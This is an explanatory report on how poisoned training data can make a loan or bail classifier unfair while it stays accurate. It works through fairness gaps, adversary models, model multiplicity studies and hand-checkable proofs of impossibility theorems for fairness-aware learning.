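# How poisoned training data can make a model unfair without making it inaccurate

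## Accuracy, group fairness and poisoned training data

Banks and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan or bail. Such a model learns from records of past cases, and its quality is usually measured by accuracy, the share of new cases on which it gives the correct answer. A second measure, group fairness, compares how the model treats groups that differ in a protected attribute such as sex or race. A model can be accurate and still treat one group unfairly. Since about 2020, a small body of research has examined whether someone could produce such a model deliberately by tampering with the records from which it learns.

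Data poisoning is the deliberate altering or adding of training records to change what a model learns. Security researchers first studied it mainly as a way of making models less accurate. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) instead used it to put one group at a disadvantage without large effects on overall accuracy. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved that in some learning problems no training method can rule out such an attack.

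People tend to notice a model that makes many mistakes, but an accurate but unfair model can stay in use for a long time before anyone notices, especially if the institution does not collect applicants' group membership when making decisions, to protect their privacy. Konstantinov and Lampert offer this as an observation about practice and give no measurements. It is plausible because measuring accuracy requires only decisions and outcomes, while measuring fairness also requires knowing each person's group.

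### A loan classifier and its two fairness gaps

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each of its past records has three parts. The input x is the application, which lists the applicant's income, debts and years in their present job. The attribute a gives the applicant's group, with a = 0 for the smaller group and a = 1 for the larger. The label y is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not.

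A classifier h is a rule that takes an application and returns 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). In Konstantinov and Lampert's setting, the classifier uses only x, although the training records also contain a. Its decisions can still depend on group, because a postcode or job history can carry much of the same information as a.

A learner is any procedure that takes a dataset and returns a classifier. This deliberately broad definition includes procedures that clean the data first, build fairness into the training, or correct the classifier's outputs afterwards, and it sets no limit on computing time. The hypothesis space is the set of classifiers the learner can choose from, for example every rule of the form "approve if income minus debt payments exceeds some threshold".

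These terms come from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. In that theory, a learner succeeds if, with high probability, it returns a classifier with a small error. The basic theory assumes that the training records and the future cases come from the same source, an assumption that poisoning violates.

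The table shows one classifier's decisions on 1,000 applicants. The numbers are round rather than realistic, and they are based on the assumption that someone knows what each applicant would have done with the money.

| | Applicants | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would not repay | Of these, approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (A = 1) | 800 | 400 | 360 | 400 | 40 | 400 |
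| Smaller group (A = 0) | 200 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 430 | 500 | 50 | 480 |

If these 1,000 people are representative of the population, dividing each count by 1,000 gives a probability. The group shares are P0 = 0.2 and P1 = 0.8. The qualified shares, P10 = 0.1 and P11 = 0.4, are the fractions of the whole population that belong to each group and would repay.

The risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on a new case:

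R(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

Here the classifier refuses 40 people in the larger group who would have repaid and approves 40 who would not. In the smaller group the numbers are 30 and 10. That makes 120 errors in 1,000 cases, or a risk of 0.12 and an accuracy of 88%.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

D_par(h) = | P(h(X) = 1 given A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 given A = 1) |

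The bank approves 80 of the 200 applicants in the smaller group (40%) and 400 of the 800 in the larger group (50%), a gap of 10 percentage points.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

D_opp(h) = | P(h(X) = 1 given A = 0, Y = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 given A = 1, Y = 1) |

The bank approves 70% of those who would repay in the smaller group and 90% in the larger, so this gap is 0.20. For equal opportunity, Konstantinov and Lampert define group 0 as the group with the smaller qualified share, whatever its total size. In the loan example, group 0 is the same under both conventions.

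A classifier that makes no errors always has an equal opportunity gap of zero, because it approves every qualified person in both groups, but it can still have a demographic parity gap. If only 60 of the 200 people in the smaller group would repay, it would approve 30% of that group and 50% of the larger one, a gap of 0.20. A classifier can also have no gap of either kind and still be inaccurate. For example, a bank that refused everybody would be wrong about half of the applicants in the table.

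For this reason, the useful quantity is often excess unfairness, which is a classifier's gap minus the gap of the best classifier in the hypothesis space. If the best available loan rule has a demographic parity gap of 0.04, the rule in the table has an excess of 0.06.

Other papers measure the same disparity differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Solans and colleagues divide one approval rate by the other instead of subtracting. By that measure, the table's classifier scores 40/50 = 0.8, the lowest value that the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accepts. The abbreviation EOD means the equal opportunity gap in some papers and the equalized odds difference in others. The equalized odds difference also compares the approval rates of each group's unqualified members, and takes the larger of the two differences.

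### Where outside records enter, and who would tamper with them

An attacker can poison a model by supplying some of its training records, without access to the finished model. Konstantinov and Lampert point to surveys and online polls, whose demographic answers are difficult and expensive to verify, and to datasets that developers crowdsource or collect from web pages. The bank in the example might also buy repayment histories from a third-party supplier, and would then rely on others to have checked them.

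The attacker may also be an insider. Solans and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds a tool for predicting reoffending and samples the training data to bias the tool against certain people. They also describe a case with no attacker, in which human annotators systematically mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour. A worst-case analysis also covers such honest errors if they affect no more of the data than the analysis allows.

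Two related kinds of attack fall outside the definition. In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises a single input to a model that was trained on sound data. In model poisoning, several organisations train a model together and one of them submits doctored model parameters instead of doctored records. *Fairis* (2026), which presents a defence for such collaborative training, describes an existing model-poisoning attack that adds group bias while maintaining overall accuracy.

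Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, name two motives for making a model unfair. Some attackers could profit from biased decisions, for instance in credit or loan applications. Others might want to damage a government agency's credibility by making its model look unfair. A good accuracy score helps both kinds of attacker. Those seeking profit want the bias to stay hidden, while those targeting an agency want it to come out, but preferably after the agency has started to use the model.

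In *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025), the attacker's objective is to widen the disparity between groups while preserving overall performance, so that the attack goes undetected if nobody monitors fairness for the affected group.

### The malicious adversary

Proving anything about poisoning requires specifying what the attacker can do. Konstantinov and Lampert use the malicious adversary, a model that Valiant (1985) introduced in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* and Kearns and Li developed in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. The original work did not consider fairness. Kearns and Li were concerned with faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment, and they chose a worst-case model because they saw no good reason to expect real errors to take a convenient form. With fairness added, the model works as follows.

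1. Chance draws n clean records (x, a, y) independently from the true population.
2. Chance then marks each record, independently of the others, with probability α. This is the corruption rate, and it lies below one half.
3. The adversary replaces the marked records with anything at all: new inputs, new groups, new labels. The unmarked records stay as they were.
4. The learner receives the resulting dataset, which still has n records, and returns a classifier. It does not know which records the adversary touched.

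The adversary knows the learner, the true population and the whole clean dataset, and has unlimited computing power. The learner has only the corrupted records. Risk and fairness gaps are defined on the true population, so the poison affects what the learner learns but not how the result is evaluated.

In a dataset of 10,000 loan records, 2,000 of them from the smaller group, α = 0.05 means that about 500 records are randomly selected for corruption, including about 100 from the smaller group. The adversary can replace all 500 with invented applicants from that group. The dataset then contains about 1,900 real records from the group and 500 false ones, so a corruption rate of 5% overall becomes about 21% within the group. The effect is stronger for smaller groups.

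A stronger adversary also chooses which records to alter, which learning theorists call nasty noise. In the loan example, the smaller group has about 1,000 records of people who repaid. A malicious adversary would get about 50 of those by chance, whereas a nasty one could use all its alterations there and remove half of them. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, describe malicious noise as additive because the clean records that survive are still a random sample, with false ones mixed in.

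Blanc and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, the lowest error that any learner with a deterministic rule can guarantee is α/(1 − α) under malicious noise and 2α under nasty noise. At α = 0.05, these errors are 5.3% and 10%. The malicious adversary is the better choice for impossibility results because it is weaker, and a nasty adversary can force any outcome that it can. Konstantinov and Lampert chose the malicious adversary for this reason, and left open whether a nasty one could do even more damage to fairness.

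Weaker adversaries can change only part of a record. One who controls only labels can change "repaid" to "defaulted" on a real application, but cannot invent an applicant. One who controls only group attributes can change only the group recorded for a real applicant. Konstantinov and Lampert cite earlier work that recovers a fair model in both situations, given suitable assumptions about the corruption. A guarantee against false labels therefore does not cover a supplier who can fabricate whole records.

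Whether errors in the training data are deliberate matters as much as how many records they affect. Servedio explains that if labels flip purely at random, efficient learning algorithms exist for many problems at any flip rate below one half. So a dataset with 30% random label errors may be less of a problem than one in which an adversary wrote 5% of the records.

### Comparing budgets

Experimental papers often state the attacker's budget in another unit. Mehrabi and colleagues and Chan and Tong leave the clean data in place and add poisoned records, whose number is a fraction ε of the clean ones. With n clean records the attacker adds εn, and the poisoned share of the total is

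α = εn / (n + εn) = ε / (1 + ε)

In the other direction, ε = α/(1 − α), which also appears in the proofs of Konstantinov and Lampert. The two descriptions match because marking records at random leaves a random sample of clean records. For example, replacing 500 records out of 10,000 amounts to adding 500 false records to 9,500 clean ones. The only difference is that the number of marked records varies a little by chance, which hardly matters in a large dataset.

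The last column below applies the conversion to the loan example, where P0 = 0.2. It gives the poisoned share of the smaller group's records, ε/(ε + P0), if the attacker assigns every false record to that group.

| Poisoned records added, per clean record (ε) | Share of all records (α) | Share of the smaller group's records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 56% |
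| 0.50 | 33% | 71% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 83% |

The two units are nearly equal for small budgets, so confusing them does little harm, but they diverge for large ones. Mehrabi and colleagues tested values of ε up to 1 on data that included German credit records, with gender as the protected attribute. At ε = 1 the attacker has written half of the training data, which is just beyond the range α < 0.5 that the malicious adversary model allows. A supplier who provides half of a bank's records could poison that much data, while a few dishonest survey respondents would have a budget no larger than the one in the table's top row.

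## Work out how much unfairness an accuracy score can hide

A classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each group, weighted by group share:

accuracy = P0 × (accuracy in group 0) + P1 × (accuracy in group 1)

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the population. In the loan example, the classifier correctly classifies 80% of the smaller group and 90% of the larger one, so its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%. A small group can therefore fare badly with little effect on the total. If a group makes up 5% of the population and accuracy within it falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point.

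A tester could easily miss a fall of that size, even though it means ten extra errors among about 50 people. On 1,000 test cases, the score of a classifier that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points, so chance alone often moves it by a point. Comparing the model with a sound earlier one on the same 1,000 cases would cancel much of this variation, but a buyer who has only the finished model can't do that.

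The fall can also disappear from the total, since a rise of 1.05 points in the other 95% of the population makes up for it. Even the accuracy within each group can stay the same while the treatment gets worse. The loan classifier's 40 errors in the smaller group are 30 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful approvals. Suppose it instead refused 40 people who would have repaid and wrongly approved nobody. Accuracy would still be 80% in the group and 88% overall. But the approval rate among the group's qualified members would drop from 70% to 60%, the equal opportunity gap would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, and the demographic parity gap would rise from 0.10 to 0.20.

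### Gender Shades, a case without an adversary

In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes how they collected photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, balanced by gender and skin type. All three programs were much less accurate for darker-skinned women. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) reports a drop in accuracy of over 30% compared with lighter-skinned men.

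The balance of the test set mattered. If darker-skinned women had made up only 5% of the photographs, a 30-point shortfall in their group's accuracy would have lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, recreated these conditions with their own classifier. It was 98.4% accurate on one standard collection of photographs and 94.4% accurate on a second, where it misclassified 23.1% of the women and 0.7% of the men. For those error rates to give 94.4% accuracy, women must have made up about 22% of the second collection. With equal numbers of women and men, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of about 88%.

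*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes a follow-up study that found similar disparities in other commercial systems and evaluated companies by how much they had reduced the gaps between subgroups. *Saving Face* (2020) tested services from companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Clarifai's gender classifier, the only one not publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps than its competitors'. Public testing may have pushed the other companies to improve, though comparing so few companies can't establish that.

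*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) lists the causes of these gaps as an open problem and cites an analysis in which skin type itself had little effect on the classifiers' decisions. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reported much smaller gaps at competitive accuracy when fairness was made a goal of training.

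The problem extends beyond face images. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that a model can be highly accurate while its performance follows stereotypes. It advised against choosing a model for sensitive uses based on accuracy alone.

### Two limits on the fairness gaps

The risk R, the group shares and the qualified shares together limit how large each fairness gap can be. Both derivations were done for this report and use only the definitions given earlier.

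For equal opportunity, let m0 be the fraction of qualified people in group 0 whom the classifier refuses, and m1 the same fraction in group 1. Every such refusal is an error, so together they can't exceed the risk:

m0 × P10 + m1 × P11 ≤ R

It follows that m0 is at most R/P10 and m1 is at most R/P11. Group 0 is the group with the smaller qualified share, so R/P10 is the larger of these two bounds. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between m0 and m1, and a difference between two positive numbers can't exceed the larger one. Therefore:

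D_opp ≤ R / P10

The gap reaches this limit if every error is a refusal of a qualified person in group 0.

For demographic parity, the starting point is each group's base rate, the fraction of its members who would repay. This is b0 = P10/P0 in the smaller group and b1 = P11/P1 in the larger. A classifier without errors would approve exactly these fractions. Wrongful approvals raise a group's approval rate and wrongful refusals lower it, so the approval rate can't differ from the base rate by more than the group's error rate, e0 or e1:

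D_par ≤ |b0 − b1| + e0 + e1

The two error rates must also satisfy P0 × e0 + P1 × e1 = R. Errors in the smaller group are the cheapest way to make e0 + e1 large, because each one is a bigger fraction of its group. If all the errors fall there, the sum is R/P0, which gives the second limit:

D_par ≤ |b0 − b1| + R / P0

Suppose R = 2% and P10 = 2%. Among 10,000 applicants, 200 are qualified members of the smaller group, and the classifier makes 200 errors. It could refuse all 200 of those people, decide every other case correctly, and still be 98% accurate. The equal opportunity gap would be 100 percentage points. If the smaller group has 400 members and half of each group would repay, the approval rates would be 0% for the smaller group and 50% for the larger one. The demographic parity gap would then be 50 points, exactly the limit of 0 + 0.02/0.04.

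The next table gives the largest possible equal opportunity gap, in percentage points, for several values of accuracy and P10.

| Accuracy | P10 = 2% | P10 = 5% | P10 = 10% | P10 = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 98% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 95% | 100 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

These limits are worst cases. In the loan example, R = 0.12 and P10 = 0.1, so the first limit allows any equal opportunity gap, while the actual gap is 0.20. The second allows a demographic parity gap of up to 0.60, but 120 errors could produce a gap of at most 0.525. The smaller group has only 100 qualified people who could be wrongly refused, so the other 20 errors must fall in the larger group, where each has less effect.

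The limits are useful because an institution can calculate them without a record of any individual's group. It needs estimates of each group's base rate and share of the applicants, which it would have to get from elsewhere if it doesn't collect demographic data. It also needs the model's true risk, and a test set from the same untrusted supplier as the training data may give a misleading estimate of that.

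They also require very high accuracy. To guarantee an equal opportunity gap below 5 points when P10 is 2%, a classifier must be right 99.9% of the time. On many prediction problems, classifiers are much less accurate than that. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies between 73% and 82% in experiments on three public datasets about income, employment and mortgages. At 82% accuracy, the first limit doesn't rule out a gap of any size unless qualified members of the smaller group make up more than 18% of the population.

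### What "perfectly accurate" can mean

One meaning of "perfectly accurate" is that a classifier makes no errors. As noted earlier, such a classifier has no equal opportunity gap, and any demographic parity gap equals the difference in base rates. An attacker can't make it less fair without causing errors, because all its decisions are already correct.

The phrase can also describe a classifier that is as accurate as any other in the hypothesis space. Konstantinov and Lampert use "optimal in terms of accuracy" in this sense in their theorem on accurate but unfair classifiers. Such a classifier may still make many errors, and other equally accurate classifiers may treat the groups differently.

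Ties are easy to construct. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 loan applicants submit identical applications, and 20 of them would repay. The classifier has to treat all 40 alike, so it makes 20 errors whether it approves or refuses them. Now suppose 30 of the 40 belong to the smaller group, and half of the applicants from each group would repay. Refusing instead of approving them lowers the smaller group's approval rate by 15 points and the larger group's by 1.25. If the smaller group already had the lower rate, the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps both widen by 13.75 points, while accuracy stays the same.

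### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

When many models are equally accurate on the same task, researchers call this "model multiplicity". They call the set of nearly best models the "Rashomon set". Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that one model may select more people from one group than from another, while an equally accurate model selects from both at similar rates. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls such differences between models "fairness multiplicity".

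More decisions can change than the accuracy figures might suggest. When two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Two classifiers that each have risk R can therefore differ on up to 2R of all cases. For the loan classifier, that is up to 240 of the 1,000 applicants.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how much decisions can differ between competing models with similar accuracy. Discrepancy is the largest fraction of decisions that can change when one competing model replaces the original, and ambiguity is the fraction of people whose decision changes under at least one competing model. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) calculated both on COMPAS records of criminal defendants, using models made of short if-then rules. With a 1% loss of accuracy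 allowed, a single competing model could change 11% of the predictions, and 29% of the people received conflicting predictions from models within that tolerance.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple formula to show that most of this freedom lies in uncertain cases. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the most accurate rule is to approve when p is above one half. Reversing that decision adds |2p − 1| errors on average, which is zero at p = 0.5, 0.1 at p = 0.55 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. If the bank in the example refused 20 members of the smaller group who each had a 55% chance of repaying, it would add two expected errors. Accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points, while the group's approval rate would fall by 10 percentage points.

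Group size also matters because reversing one decision changes a small group's approval rate more than a large group's. Dai and colleagues used this to close gaps, sorting people in each group by how much would be lost by reversing their decisions and starting with the smallest loss. On German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan records, removing the demographic parity gap this way required changing the decisions for 11.6% of the women and 3.3% of the men. The same arithmetic would apply to widening a gap.

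An adversary who supplies training data can influence the choice of the final model only indirectly. But when many models fit the clean data about equally well, a situation called multiplicity, a few false records may be enough to make the learner select a different one.

### How wide the range is in practice

Hays and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, training about four million models. They repeatedly drew samples of 3,000 records from each of their three datasets and retrained standard methods, including logistic regression and random forests, on random parts of each sample. They measured the gap between the rates at which each model selected people recorded as White and everyone else. The highest and lowest gaps often differed by about 20 percentage points. For almost every combination of dataset and method, the best and worst accuracies differed by less than five points.

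But the extremes were rare. In eight of the nine combinations of dataset and standard method, the gap had a standard deviation of only about one to two points. An honest developer who trains one model will therefore usually get a gap near the average, while someone looking for an extreme can choose from a much wider range. Hays and colleagues also caution that lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more. They expect larger samples to produce less variation, so a large bank would probably see a narrower range than theirs.

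A targeted search finds more than random retraining does. Dai and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would have to be lost to remove the demographic parity gap completely. The loss was under half a percentage point on German Credit and on a dataset of health records, and slightly over two points on Adult, a set of US census records. The calculation covers every possible pattern of decisions, including some that no ordinary training method would produce, so a real learner may have less room to change fairness at little loss of accuracy than these figures suggest.

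Most work on multiplicity looks for the fairest model, but an attacker wants the least fair one. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, measured both extremes using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They considered simple models based on age and prior offences whose training loss, a measure of prediction error, was within 1% of that of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The difference between the average predictions for black and white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120 across these models. For COMPAS, it was 0.194.

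Choosing among equally accurate models could change the disparity a lot, but could not remove it on some measures. Among people who did not reoffend, every model in the set gave black defendants higher average predictions than white defendants, by at least 0.044.

More complex models vary too. For *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the data. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On a separate test set with demographic labels, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points.

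The six models' overall error on a third test set varied by 8.57 points, so a broader accuracy test would have revealed that they were different. This weakens the evidence of hidden unfairness. But when Ginjala and colleagues controlled for overall error, 81% of the variation in their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups remained. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

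A model's fairness figure can change without retraining. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used one language model in two numerical configurations to predict who was employed. The more compact configuration, which stores and processes numbers less precisely, selected 54% of people, while the other selected 45%. The demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, enough to pass a test with a tolerance of 0.05. The change was within sampling error, and Zhang and Chu don't conclude that the compact configuration is fairer. Their result is a reason to distrust a fairness verdict, pass or fail, that depends on a point or two.

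In practice, an attacker may not have to keep accuracy constant. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of two legal standards for lending, reports that financial institutions often accept an alternative model if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the original. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, a few participants described using this tolerance to reduce discrimination, by developing thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. The tolerance can also work against the smaller group. If qualified members of that group make up 10% of applicants, two extra percentage points of error are enough to refuse another fifth of those qualified members.

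## See why no training method can rule the attack out

Equally accurate classifiers can treat a group very differently, so a bank that can't trust its training data would want a method that reliably picks a fair one. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that no method can do this for every learning problem. Their proof uses only two imaginary populations, two classifiers and some arithmetic with percentages, so a reader can check it by hand.

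Their paper contains four theorems of this type. In Theorems 3 and 4, the learner returns a classifier that is as accurate as any available but much less fair than it could have been. In Theorems 1 and 2, the classifier is also less accurate than it could have been.

### Two worlds with the same training data

All four proofs use the method of induced distributions, which Kearns and Li introduced to show that malicious errors limit accuracy. Diochnos (2026) still teaches it as the standard way to prove negative results about malicious noise in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

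A simple case that leaves out fairness shows how the argument works. Suppose about 5% of a bank's applicants have income from abroad. In one possible world, all of them repay, and the right classifier approves them. In another, none of them repay, and the right classifier refuses them.

Suppose an adversary controls 500 of the bank's 10,000 records. Of the 9,500 genuine records, 500 describe applicants with foreign income. The adversary writes 500 more records of such applicants, with the opposite outcome to the genuine ones. In both worlds, the bank then sees 500 applicants with foreign income who repaid and 500 who defaulted.

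A learner can respond only to the data it receives, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it approves these applicants, it is wrong about all of them in the second world, and if it refuses them, it is wrong about all of them in the first. Either choice risks misclassifying 500/9,500 of the population, or 5.3%, which is the earlier limit α/(1 − α) for malicious noise. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the records of these applicants still split evenly.

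Kearns and Li proved this limit for almost any set of classifiers. Under it, a learner can guarantee 90% accuracy only if the corruption rate is below about 9%. Their proof requires only that the set contain two classifiers that both give some inputs a favourable decision, both give others an unfavourable one, and disagree in both directions on the rest.

The fairness theorems also rely on two worlds that produce identical training data. In Theorems 3 and 4, the worlds differ only in which group some applicants belong to.

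### Theorem 4: equal opportunity

Theorem 4 applies to any corruption rate α below one half and any qualified shares P10 ≤ P11 that add up to less than 1. It also requires at least five distinct inputs. Under these conditions there is a finite hypothesis space with the following property. For every learner, there is a population with those qualified shares, a malicious adversary with corruption rate α, and a classifier h* in the hypothesis space, such that with probability at least one half:

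- the learner's classifier and h* both have the lowest risk in the hypothesis space, and
- the learner's classifier has a larger equal opportunity gap than h*, by at least min{ α/(2(1 − α)P10) × (1 − P10/P11), 1 − P10/P11 }.

If qualified members of group 0 make up 2% of the population (P10 = 0.02) and qualified members of group 1 make up 30% (P11 = 0.30), the other 68% would not repay. With α = 0.01, the formula gives an excess unfairness of at least 0.236.

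The proof uses five kinds of application, x1 to x5. Two of them are rare, and each of these makes up the following share of the population:

q = α/(2(1 − α)) = 0.01/1.98 ≈ 0.00505

Suppose the rare x3 applicants prove their income with a foreign tax return, and the rare x4 applicants prove it with an accountant's letter. Both kinds of applicant always repay. In World 0, the tax returns come from group 0 and the letters from group 1. In World 1, the groups are swapped.

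The hypothesis space contains only two classifiers, h0 and h1. For example, the bank's software might be able to process only one of the two documents. The classifier h0 accepts tax returns, h1 accepts letters, and they agree about everyone else.

| Input | Outcome | Group in World 0 | Group in World 1 | Share of population | h0 | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | repays | 1 | 1 | 29.495% | approves | approves |
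| x2 | repays | 0 | 0 | 1.495% | approves | approves |
| x3 (tax return) | repays | 0 | 1 | 0.505% | approves | refuses |
| x4 (letter) | repays | 1 | 0 | 0.505% | refuses | approves |
| x5 | defaults | 0 | 0 | 68% | refuses | refuses |

The construction puts everyone who would default in group 0, which makes that group 70% of the population. This is odd, but the proof would work with them in either group, because the equal opportunity gap is calculated only from qualified people.

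Each classifier wrongly refuses one kind of applicant, 0.505% of the population, and decides every other case correctly. Both are therefore 99.495% accurate in both worlds.

The classifiers h0 and h1 differ in fairness. In World 0, h0 refuses the applicants with letters, who belong to group 1. They make up 0.505% of the population, and qualified members of group 1 make up 30%, so h0 refuses 1.7% of the qualified members of group 1 and none of those in group 0. Its equal opportunity gap is 0.00505/0.30 ≈ 0.017. h1 refuses the same number of people, but they come from the qualified members of group 0, who make up 2% of the population, so its gap is 0.00505/0.02 ≈ 0.25.

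In World 1 the two documents swap places, so h1 has the gap of 0.017 and h0 the gap of 0.25. h0 is therefore fairer in World 0, and h1 in World 1. Choosing the wrong one increases the gap by 0.2525 − 0.0168 ≈ 0.236, the amount given in the theorem.

### The replaced records

At α = 0.01, the adversary controls about 1,000 of 100,000 training records. In World 0, it turns half of them into tax-return applicants from group 1 and the other half into letter applicants from group 0, all of whom repaid. Such people exist only in World 1. In World 1, the adversary invents tax-return applicants from group 0 and letter applicants from group 1.

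The next table gives the average number of records of each kind.

| Input, group, outcome | World 0: genuine | World 0: false | World 1: genuine | World 1: false | Total in either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, group 1, repaid | 29,200 | 0 | 29,200 | 0 | 29,200 |
| x2, group 0, repaid | 1,480 | 0 | 1,480 | 0 | 1,480 |
| x3, group 0, repaid | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| x3, group 1, repaid | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
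| x4, group 0, repaid | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| x4, group 1, repaid | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| x5, group 0, defaulted | 67,320 | 0 | 67,320 | 0 | 67,320 |
| All records | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The learner sees only the kinds of record and their totals, which are the same in both worlds. Actual counts vary by chance but follow the same probability distribution in both. In the table, q is chosen to give the adversary 500 false records for each document, enough to hide the true group of 500 genuine applicants.

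For any learner, let p be the probability that it returns h1 from data of this kind. Since both worlds produce the same distribution of data, p is the same in both. The learner makes the wrong choice with probability p in World 0, where h1 is the less fair classifier, and with probability 1 − p in World 1, where h0 is less fair. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, which completes the proof for these numbers.

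### Why the usual remedies fail

The argument does not depend on how the learner works. With a million records, the bank would only know more precisely that each of the four combinations of document and group makes up 0.5% of the data.

Cleaning the data doesn't help either. Suppose the learner deletes every tax return from group 1 and every letter from group 0. In World 0, this removes exactly the false records, but in World 1 it removes all the genuine records of these applicants and keeps the false ones.

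A fairness constraint limits the gap measured on the training data, so it can't distinguish between the two classifiers. In the poisoned data, each refuses 500 of the 2,480 people in group 0 who appear to be qualified, and 500 of the 30,200 in group 1. Both therefore show a gap of 0.185, although their true gaps are 0.017 and 0.25. A bank might find 0.185 alarming and use neither classifier. The theorem doesn't cover that decision, because a learner by definition returns a classifier.

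Checking the outcomes would not expose the false records, because applicants with either document do repay. Only the group in each false record is wrong. But an adversary who could change only the group in randomly marked records would achieve little here. The clean data in World 0 contain about 505 tax-return applicants, and random marking would select only about five of them. The malicious adversary succeeds because it can turn a common record, such as a defaulter's, into a rare one.

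An adversary who chooses which records to alter could succeed by changing only the applicants' groups. They would have to reassign half of the applicants with either document, about 0.5% of the dataset.

The adversary in the proof uses few of the powers that the model allows. It only has to know which group sends which document. It doesn't need to see the genuine records, know how the learner works, or have much computing power.

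### Theorem 3: demographic parity

Theorem 3 makes the same kind of statement about approval rates. It applies to any group share P0 up to one half and needs only four distinct inputs. With probability at least one half, the learner returns a classifier with the lowest risk in the hypothesis space, whose demographic parity gap exceeds that of an equally accurate alternative by at least

min{ α/(2P0), 1 }

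The proof gives a slightly stronger bound, min{ α/(2P0P1(1 − α)), 1 }.

Suppose P0 = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Then q = 0.05/1.9 ≈ 0.0263. The two worlds again differ only in which group sends which document.

| Input | Outcome | Group in World 0 | Group in World 1 | Share of population | h0 | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | repays | 1 | 1 | 87.37% | approves | approves |
| x2 | defaults | 0 | 0 | 7.37% | refuses | refuses |
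| x3 | repays | 0 | 1 | 2.63% | approves | refuses |
| x4 | repays | 1 | 0 | 2.63% | refuses | approves |

The adversary uses the same trick as before. With 10,000 records, the poisoned data in either world contain on average 8,300 records of x1, 700 of x2, and 250 for each of the four combinations of x3 or x4 with a group. Both classifiers have a risk of 2.63%, so they are 97.4% accurate.

In World 0, h0 approves 26.3% of group 0 and 97.1% of group 1, a gap of about 0.71. h1 approves nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1, so its gap is 1. In World 1, the two gaps are swapped. In each world, the less fair classifier's gap is therefore about 0.29 larger than the other's, a little more than the 0.25 that the simpler formula guarantees.

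So even the better classifier is very unfair by this measure. Most of its gap comes from the imaginary population, in which 26.3% of group 0 and everyone in group 1 would repay. Even a classifier that made no errors would have a gap of 0.74.

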